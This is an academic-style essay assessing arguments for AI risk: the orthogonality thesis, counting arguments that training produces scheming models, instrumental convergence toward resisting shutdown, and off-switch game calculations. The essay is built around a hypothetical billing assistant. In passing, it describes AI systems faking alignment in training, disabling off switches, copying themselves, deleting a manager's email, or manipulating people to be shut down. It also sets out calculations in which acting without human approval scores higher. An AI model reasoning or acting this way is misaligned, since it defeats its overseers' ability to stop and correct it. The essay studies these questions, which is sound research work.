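The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip machine famous. In the usual version, a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells another version, in which the goal is to make exactly one million. The machine makes them but can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking.

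A reader could take all four kinds of claim from this story. The possibility claim is that a very intelligent system could have such a goal. The conditional claim is that a system with this goal and enough power would destroy us in pursuing it. The likelihood claim is that many advanced systems will have goals like this, and the particular claim is that some identified system does. Because Bostrom stipulates the goal, the story is no evidence for the likelihood or particular claims. The conditional claim is about what the machine would do with its goal, and it needs premises about the machine's abilities and options. The story supports at most a possibility claim about goals themselves.

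Bostrom calls the general form of this claim the orthogonality thesis. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He qualifies the thesis with "more or less" and "in principle".

Even a claim that something is possible needs more support than a vivid picture, as van Inwagen's example of transparent iron showed. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) illustrate the orthogonality thesis with chess computers, which differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. The thesis also requires that different goals be possible at the same level of intelligence. Chess can illustrate this too, because a programmer can reverse the scoring in a strong chess program, and the same search will then look for ways to lose. It is less obvious that this carries over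 to a large neural network, in which no single line of code contains the goal.

### Whether an intelligent machine would change its mind

Many people first react to the paperclip story by thinking that anything so clever would see that its goal was pointless. Müller and Cannon turn this reaction into an objection to the standard argument for existential risk from AI. They reconstruct that argument with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

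Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence throughout, they find the second premise doubtful, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same, and give four possibilities: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the result.

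Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could, by definition, reflect on its goals. It would also act on any goal it adopted, because a goal is what a system acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, and says this might depend on its design.

The remaining possibility is that the machine revises its goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing them, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal would usually lead to more paperclips than changing it, so the machine would usually keep it. Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to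 maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

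This is a good defence of the possibility claim. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise their goals on reflection, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible intelligent system would not. (Häggström leaves one way out, which is that there may be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. If any sufficiently intelligent system would discover such facts and act on them, the thesis is false.)

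However, the defence works because the thought experiment stipulates the machine's goal. The true maximiser and the machine that will stop when it finds something worthier could behave identically for years. The thought experiment doesn't help predict which of them a developer would get by training a neural network. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger as a doubt about what training would produce than as a refutation of the thesis.

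### From possible goals to probable ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the possibility claim from two stronger claims that people confuse with it. One is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The other is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, so knowing how intelligent a system is reveals nothing about what it wants. The name encourages the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that readers' understanding of the thesis depends on how it is presented.

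The founding papers, by Bostrom and by Stuart Armstrong, argue for the possibility claim. Even if they are right, most advanced systems could still have goals that suit people, because most developers want them to. The likelihood claim needs a separate argument, and one of the best known is the counting argument.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a careful version. He is concerned with "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode, which is roughly the stretch of activity that training scores. Several kinds of model would do well:

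- a model that values collecting gold coins
- a model that values something closely linked to this, such as collecting gold things when all the gold things happen to be coins
- a model that values the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and collects coins now so that it can pursue that other thing later.

A model of any of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training than other models that do. By this argument, training will probably produce a schemer, other things equal.

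The counting argument is better than a simple appeal to the enormous number of possible minds. Carlsmith points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories make cars all the time because they don't arrange the parts at random. According to the counting argument, training picks out models that score well, and most of those models are schemers.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the inference in this form, which he calls the "strict" counting argument. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones. If Bob was equally likely to choose any restaurant, he probably ate Chinese food. But he may prefer Mexican food, and then the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less. Similarly, training may favour one type of model over another.

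He also shows how quickly such a preference could outweigh the numbers. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the whole advantage:

$$2^{100} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} = 1.$$

A very large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the calculation is comforting only if training favors models that don't scheme. If schemers and non-schemers score equally well in every respect that affects training, no number of steps will separate them. He thinks training may well favor non-schemers, because a schemer has to spend effort planning and looking for chances to escape, which could lower its score.

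He does find the "hazy" counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still do well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled, but he still thinks the number of ways is relevant. For example, a model could also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but nobody gives that possibility much weight, partly because only one odd goal would lead to it.

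Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. This estimate applies only to models that are somewhat better than humans, pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation, and were trained by standard methods on long and varied tasks.

### The indifference assumption

The strict argument relies on the indifference assumption to get from "more" to "more probable." This assumption treats all options that nobody has ruled out as equally probable. But the result depends on how someone divides the options. Suppose 100 goals would lead to good scores in the coin example. Each of the three kinds of model that don't scheme has one of these goals, and schemers have the other 97.

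| Options treated as equally probable | Number of options | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual goals | 100 | 97% |
| The four kinds of model | 4 | 25% |
| "Schemes" and "doesn't scheme" | 2 | 50% |

The facts are the same in every row. It isn't clear how finely goals should be divided, so the first row isn't the natural choice just because it is the most detailed. "Values gold coins" could be divided into a thousand goals that differ in how much the model prefers old coins to new ones, and "paperclips" and "staples" could be merged into "office supplies".

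*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this to a geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a chord at random (a chord is a straight line between two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If they pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the opposite two corners.
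- If they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to lie in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If they pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method seems reasonable, but each treats a different thing as equally probable, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Similarly, an AI system's goals come from training, so a claim about which goals are likely has to rest on how training works. Some theorems about shutdown rely on a similar assumption of equal probabilities.

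Belrose and Pope add that the assumption seems more trustworthy than it is because people learn it from coins and dice. Manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often, but nobody has designed AI training to produce every goal equally often.

### Whether the same counting would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope's main objection is that the same style of argument leads to a conclusion known to be false. A neural network generalises if it does well on examples it didn't see in training. A network that generalises has to follow a fairly specific pattern, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. By this reasoning, there are more networks that memorise, so training should nearly always produce one.

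They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network saw only 992 problems in training. The number of rules that fit those 992 problems is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

On any problem outside the training set, only one in 19,999 of these rules gives the right answer. If training picked among them at random, the network would get almost every new problem wrong, but it learned to add.

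Some networks fit their training data but fail on new examples, and training could in principle produce one. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples, although their adjustable numbers were often close to those of networks that did well. Ordinary training still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, so training plainly does not pick at random from the networks that fit the data.

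Defenders of counting arguments reply that this objection rests on counting the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has made such arguments himself, agrees that nobody should count rules. He would count the network settings that produce each rule, and simple rules have more of them. As a toy example, suppose that every program is a string of 20 bits and can ignore any bits it doesn't need. A general rule for addition takes 5 bits to write, which leaves 15 free, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ programs carry out that rule. A program that memorises needs 10 bits to store the training answers and another 5 to fix its answers to new problems. Those 5 bits allow 32 ways of answering new problems. Each way leaves 5 bits free, so 32 programs produce it, which makes 1,024 memorising programs in all. Memorising therefore accounts for 32 ways of answering new problems and the general rule for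 only one, but 32 times as many programs carry out the general rule as memorise.

A careful counting argument can predict that networks will learn, but to support any conclusion about scheming, it must also show that schemers take up more of the possible settings than other models do. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) points out that nobody understands neural networks well enough to measure this, and Hubinger apparently agrees that we don't yet have that understanding.

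In a second reply, made in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that a model that memorises does badly on new examples, while a schemer would do well on them because it has learned general skills and performing well serves its plan. The success of deep learning is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against memorising. His reply assumes a system capable enough to understand its situation and plan far ahead. He grants that if such scheming isn't a realistic option for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

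A third reply accepts that the possible goals can be divided up in many ways, but claims that friendly goals get only a small share in almost all of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and responds with an example from biology. Probably only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet it isn't hard to set up conditions in which legs evolve again and again. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training so that friendly goals emerge just as reliably. The paper accepts that counting is some evidence, but says it is weaker the less it has to do with how people actually train these systems.

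Belrose and Pope seem to have refuted the strict argument, which Carlsmith never fully accepted, but they have weakened the hazy one less. If someone knows little about what training favours, it isn't foolish to take scheming seriously, and learning that networks generalise removes only part of that ignorance. The failure of an argument for scheming also doesn't show that scheming is very improbable. Belrose and Pope put its probability at "perhaps 0.1% or less", which requires positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to change their output only a little when their input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is worth investigating, but it hardly justifies so low a number. The hazy argument doesn't justify Carlsmith's 25% either, which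 he offers only as a rough personal estimate.

Small experiments provide mixed evidence about how goals go wrong. Another comment on the essay describes a study by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new rounds, but the system learned to go to the coin. This suggests that it is easier to train a system to have the intended goal than the counting argument implies, at least for a simple system with no awareness of being in training.

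*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* limits its conclusion to models that learn to predict text and then get light further training from human feedback. It leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. Developers now do a good deal of that training, so the essay's reassuring conclusion applies to less of current practice than it may seem to.

### Whether trained models have a single goal

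The counting argument assumes that each model has a goal to count, which Belrose and Pope also question. Some defenders could try to rescue the indifference assumption by adopting the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion to apply it only to whatever most fundamentally explains the rest. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained all its behaviour, it might be legitimate to count goals but not behaviours, and the comparison with memorising would fail.

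Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because machinery that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources and a network usually does better by specialising. They also argue that there is no fact about what a system "really" wants beyond patterns in its behaviour. For example, a frog survives by snapping at flies, which look to it like small black dots, but there may be no precise answer to whether it is really after flies or dots.

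They are probably right that a trained model has no slot for goals, but it doesn't need one to have internal goals. A woman who books a flight to New York because she wants to see her sister has no such slot in her brain, yet her wish to be there helps explain why she booked it. A trained model could have internal goals in this looser sense, and might have several that conflict.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that people who think AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One hidden assumption, he wrote, is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found their models to be psychologically much more complicated. He still took the danger seriously, and offered what he considered a more moderate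 account of how a model could come to seek power.

His critics answer that the danger comes from facts about the world and doesn't depend on a model's psychology. Some courses of action would lead to more paperclips, and a sufficiently powerful search will find them, however the system works inside. On this view, today's models seem harmless and complicated because they aren't yet very powerful. Even if one company built a capable system that didn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that did.

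People sympathetic to Amodei distinguish between understanding an incentive and acting on it. A coding assistant might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise the chance that its software gets written, and still simply write the software. Training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code will exist.

The two sides are partly defending different kinds of claim. The critics make a conditional claim about any system powerful enough to achieve very difficult things despite opposition. That claim risks becoming true by definition if they refuse to call a system powerful until it behaves as they predict. Amodei makes a claim about what is likely in the systems developers actually train, and his evidence comes from existing models. That evidence could go out of date. According to AI Frontiers, language models behave in fairly human ways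 because they learned by imitating human writing, but reinforcement learning on hard problems may push them towards the single-minded pursuit of a result. This kind of training resembles that of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which found strategies no human would have thought of.

The same article also dismisses the paperclip story because it is hard to imagine a current chatbot obsessively re-counting paperclips. It is hard to imagine, but that is no better evidence about future systems than the fact that other people find such behavior easy to imagine.

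People who are hopeful about AI and people who fear it both tend to fill the gaps in imagined cases with what they know about humans, which may mislead them if AI is unlike humans. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman in some areas but prone to mistakes that few people would make. For example, a language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the broader abilities that may go with such a score in humans. If there is no single scale, it is also unclear what the orthogonality thesis means by a "level" of intelligence.

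Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is about abilities and doesn't show that AI systems' goals will be strange too. But goals and abilities may also combine in unfamiliar ways. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to reconsider its goals partly because people do, and people who can reason about ethics usually have at least some concern for others. A model might write better moral philosophy than most professors without any of it affecting what it does about the manager's message. It might also be brilliant at planning and have no lasting goal of its own.

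## The informal argument that an advanced system would resist shutdown

A short, well-known argument concludes that if an advanced system has a lasting goal, it will probably try to keep itself running, almost whatever that goal is.

### From a chess robot to a coffee robot

The best-known early form of the argument is in "The Basic AI Drives", by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008). He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of the effect on people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the part about shutdown to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once someone turns you off, you should try to stop them. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this,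 but that people at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object.

The conditional is hard to fault, but it describes what a chess robot *should* do to serve its goal, and in 2008 Omohundro was predicting what the robot *will* do. He connected the two partly by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He also gave a reason to expect such systems. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and other people can exploit the inconsistency. A system that can improve itself has a reason to remove such flaws, so Omohundro thinks it will end up acting as if it maximised a utility function, a single measure of how desirable each outcome is.

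*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the chess robot example. The robot turns to killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. So the robot is dangerous partly because its imagined designers gave it one goal and nothing else.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned Omohundro's idea into a general thesis. An agent with a goal about the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so the agent has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

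The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more everyday example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. It can work out that it won't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch first. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The example is effective because the errand is modest. But the errand is also short, and once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to avoid being switched off, unless it keeps checking that it brought the right cup.

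### The argument in steps

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining any of several instrumental values, meaning things worth having as a means, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

The first half is about what would help an agent, and the second is about what agents will do. The philosopher David Thorstad treats them as separate claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and notes that many later writers state only the first and then assume or argue that the second follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the thesis to shutdown and gives the move from one half to the other a step of its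 own. In slightly simpler words, his reconstruction runs:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, staying in operation would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal.
2. So, across that range, agents with such goals are likely to pursue staying in operation.
3. So, across that range, they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Step 1 is about usefulness, and the word "likely" first appears in step 2. Step 3 is still conditional, because it describes agents that already have a suitable goal. A wide range of goals might include making paperclips, counting sand and calculating the digits of pi, but not the goal of any system that a company ever builds. A writer turns the conditional claim into a claim about likelihood by moving from many possible goals to many actual systems. Bostrom's phrase "many intelligent agents" makes that move easy to miss.

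To justify it, someone would need evidence about which goals training produces. But the three steps also have problems of their own.

### Whether staying on would help

One early objection was that a chess program could never try to avoid being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that the program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers told it to search. Pulling out a plug is not a chess move, so the program would never consider how to prevent it, even with more computing power.

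That is true of chess programs, so they are a poor model for Omohundro's robot, which acts in the world and can predict what people will do. It doesn't apply to the billing assistant, which has access to both the manager's message and a means of escape.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in "Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence" (2025). Anyone who claims that staying on helps with a goal needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

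The billing assistant shows why the choice of account matters. Suppose that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Staying on until Monday gives the project a better chance than stopping on Friday without leaving any notes, but it may give no better chance than stopping after a careful handover. A defender can avoid choosing an alternative by saying that the assistant compares all its options and picks the best. But then step 1 has to be that resistance is the *best* option for a wide range of goals, which is a stronger claim than that staying on would help somewhat.

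Some goals reverse step 1. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Without obstacles, such a system would switch itself off at once and be useless, so its developers would make shutdown harder to reach. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe when the system has done enough work. If the system learned to break the codes on the safe, it would use this skill to press the button rather than to harm anyone. Developers would learn that the system could hack only after it had shut itself off.

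Goldstein and Robinson propose shutdown-seeking systems as a safety measure, but the proposal is also a useful test of the argument. Such a system can be as intelligent as Omohundro's robot and as good at choosing means. It seeks shutdown instead of resisting it only because its goal is different.

Other parts of instrumental convergence still apply to a system whose goal is to be shut down. It has a reason to resist developers who try to remove that goal, since without it the system would be less likely to shut down. It may also try to manipulate people into turning it off, a problem that Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015. For example, a system that was supposed to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until someone turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown, in which developers first cut the system's computing power until it can do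 almost nothing, so that misbehaving becomes a poor way to reach its goal.

The proposal is also vulnerable to errors in training. Goldstein and Robinson admit that a system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button rather than about shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

In each row of the following table, the billing assistant has a different goal. It always reads the same message and picks whatever serves that goal best.

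| Goal assumed | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Finish the project itself | Resists, if resistance is likely to work |
| Have the project finished by anyone | Writes good notes and stops, if a second assistant will take over |
| Finish the project, but obey any request to stop | Stops |
| Be shut down | Stops as soon as it can |
| Press a shutdown button as often as possible | Disconnects the button and keeps pressing it |

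The table doesn't show how common each goal will be, but a reader who thinks an advanced system would obviously resist shutdown is probably assuming it has the goal in the first row.

### From useful to chosen

Even if step 1 is true of some system, step 2 doesn't follow, because agents can have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

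The argument can still apply to an agent with several goals. A robot in Omohundro's talk that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has two reasons to stay on. The argument depends on whether any of the agent's goals count against resisting, and on how much weight those goals have. Thorstad therefore thinks that step 1 has to be about an agent's whole set of goals and include an account of how the agent balances them when they conflict.

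A small model makes this precise. Suppose that the billing assistant gives the value $V$ to a finished project and the value $w$ to complying with a request to stop. Let $r$ be the probability that the project gets finished if the assistant resists, and $c$ the probability that it gets finished if the assistant complies. If the assistant adds these values up and picks the better option, it resists when

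$$rV > cV + w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad (r - c)V > w.$$

Step 1 requires only that $r$ is larger than $c$. With the invented values $V = 1$, $r = 0.7$ and $c = 0.1$, staying on is extremely useful for the project, but the assistant resists only if $w$ is less than 0.6. The informal argument includes no premise about $w$. The chess and coffee robots resist because $w$ is set to zero in both examples.

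The model also assumes that the assistant calculates and always takes the better option. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees. A system that pursued this goal far more aggressively would upgrade the house, fund research and found a mining empire to reach the same temperature. Many possible systems fall between these two, such as a robot that tidies a house well by following a huge number of simple rules and never looks for new ways to do it.

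Grace doubts that customers will want the AI systems that pursue goals most determinedly. If small mistakes in their goals lead to large harms, buyers have a reason to prefer more predictable systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Grace also questions whether self-improvement would make systems consistent, as Omohundro expects. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that something is wrong and lowers its valuation of oranges to match pears, its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks that such failed repairs are probably less common than successful ones, so the example is only a reason to doubt that self-improvement always produces a perfect maximiser.

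Her guess in 2022 was that training mostly produced systems closer to the rule-following robot. Developers have since trained many agents to pursue results over long tasks, so that guess is less reassuring now. The logical point still holds, though, because an agent can work hard on a billing system for weeks without treating everything that might interrupt it as an obstacle.

Another objection concerns goal preservation, which Bostrom also lists among the convergent means and considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. In "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence", Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because once it abandons the goal, the goal is no longer one it has. If they are right, an assistant that lost all interest in the billing project when it read the manager's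 message would have made no mistake in its choice of means.

The timing objection weakens the argument about shutdown only to a limited extent. An assistant that copies itself on Wednesday to escape a shutdown on Friday still has its goal on Wednesday. A system may also judge every action by its current goal, including the action of changing that goal, as Häggström's paperclip machine does. It would then tend to keep the goal whether or not rationality requires it to. The objection matters more for the related prediction that systems will resist retraining.

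### When carrying on would be catastrophic

People often use the argument to answer a common objection to worries about AI, that someone could always switch a dangerous system off. Thorstad argues that step 3 is about the wrong situations to answer this objection. It has to show that systems are likely to avoid shutdown in situations where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

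An assistant that finishes one last file after receiving a stop command might still have goals that a catastrophe would ruin. If it is working on billing software and cares at all whether anyone uses it, it needs customers to exist. As Thorstad says, a catastrophe would set back many final goals, so the argument has to assume either that the system places no value on human welfare or that something else outweighs it.

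Thorstad's paper on power-seeking also argues that evidence that agents pursue some money or power is only weak evidence that they would pursue it regardless of the harm. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control of humanity. Thorstad describes two ways a system could come to disempower people. It might give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or it might value its other goals so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs that harm. Bostrom's machine that only calculates the digits of pi gives people no weight at all, so it would disempower them whenever it expected to calculate more digits that way.

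Thorstad is right that this conclusion needs stronger premises, but his version of step 3 overlooks that whether a system resists depends on the consequences it expects, which may differ from the actual ones. A system that cared a great deal about people could resist shutdown for an ordinary reason, such as finishing a project, because it hadn't realised that the project was dangerous. A request to stop should make it less sure of its judgment, though it might attribute the request to a misunderstanding. Resistance could also do serious damage far short of extinction, which would matter to a company deciding whether to install the assistant.

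### How defenders can reply

Defenders can say that the argument was only about a tendency. Omohundro defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and in 2016 he wrote that he had expected people to respond by working out how to design safe systems. Even a weak tendency can matter if a system is interrupted often enough. If customers interrupt an assistant 100,000 times a year and it resists one interruption in a thousand, it will resist about 100 times a year.

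This is a fair defence of the argument as a warning to designers. But the figure of one in a thousand is invented, and the argument includes no real estimate. The "unless" also matters, because developers do try to counteract the tendency by training systems to follow instructions. If they succeed, the drive could be real in Omohundro's sense and never show up in a product.

The next reply is that training may not instil the countervailing goals firmly enough. The boat that circled for points and the system that kept collecting shields both learned the wrong behaviour, and Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. A system trained to obey stop requests might similarly learn something narrower than its developers intended, such as obeying them only when little is at stake.

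Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that these errors should become rarer and smaller as systems learn from more of human life. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the quickest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do. A system that gave human welfare very little weight could produce the same answer, because doing so would not hinder its other aims.

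Grace has a better argument for optimism. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators that have learned from photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person who writes down a robot's goals by hand might forget to include a prohibition on murder, but a system that learns from a vast amount of human behaviour is unlikely to miss it entirely. This is a good reason to think the chess robot is a poor model of a trained system. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone can see whether a face has a nose, while developers can't so easily check how much weight a system gives to a stop request when the stakes are high. Grace also accepts that her reasoning fails for a system that only pretends to have the goals its developers want.

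Defenders also argue that a highly capable agent might find a way to avoid shutdown even if its designers have blocked every one they can think of. Bostrom warns that such an agent may pursue its instrumental values in ways that don't readily occur to us, so people can predict that it will pursue them but not how.

Greater ability doesn't by itself supply a motive to resist. But in the model above, it affects which motives are strong enough. If a more capable assistant could raise $r$ from 0.7 to 0.95, it would resist unless $w$ were at least 0.85, so a scruple that had been strong enough before might no longer be. Greater ability can also weaken the reason to resist, because a better assistant might finish most of the work by Friday or leave excellent notes for its successor. If this raised $c$ to 0.8, a $w$ of only 0.15 would be enough to make it stop.

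How developers frame the scruple may matter as much as how much weight it carries. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagines designers who give a system a revulsion against changing its own code. The system treats the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the computations that it is averse to doing itself. An assistant with an aversion to touching its off switch could likewise leave the switch alone but delete the manager's email. An assistant that wanted people to remain able to stop it would have a reason to leave both alone. The two assistants would behave identically in any test that involved only the switch.

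## What theorems about shutdown prove

The last section's inequality for the billing assistant is a very small theorem. If its premises hold, the assistant resists exactly when $(r-c)V > w$. But the algebra can't show that a real assistant decides this way, or how much weight $w$ it would give to a request to stop.

Researchers have proved more general results about shutdown, but these have the same limitation. A proof shows that a conclusion must follow from its premises, but not whether the systems people build meet those premises. In the notation of the first section, it sets $P(R \mid C)$ to 1 and leaves $P(C)$ unknown.

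Theorems about shutdown are useful because mathematicians, unlike storytellers, have to write down every premise. Some of the theorems describe agents that let people switch them off, and others describe agents that resist. These results don't contradict each other because they start from different premises.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proved the best-known hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever the human would value most, but it isn't sure what that is, while the human knows.

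Suppose the billing assistant is thinking of moving the firm's records to the new software tonight. It believes that the move is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.9, and −20 with probability 0.1, perhaps because a week of invoices would vanish. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7.$$

If it waits for a manager who never makes mistakes, the manager allows the good move and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

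$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

Waiting is better by 2, which is the expected loss that the manager prevents. The same reasoning works for any beliefs about the action's value $u$:

$$E[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(E[u], 0).$$

The left side is the average result when a human picks the better of $u$ and 0 after learning $u$, and the right side is the average result when the robot has to pick before learning it. Choosing after learning $u$ can't be worse on average, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a separate preference for keeping it.

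Real managers make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of move it is, waiting is worth

$$9(1 - e) - 2e = 9 - 11e.$$

At an error rate $e$ of 30%, $9 - 11e$ comes to 5.7, which is less than 7, so the assistant does better by going ahead without asking. The best choice changes at an error rate of about 18%, where $9 - 11e = 7$.

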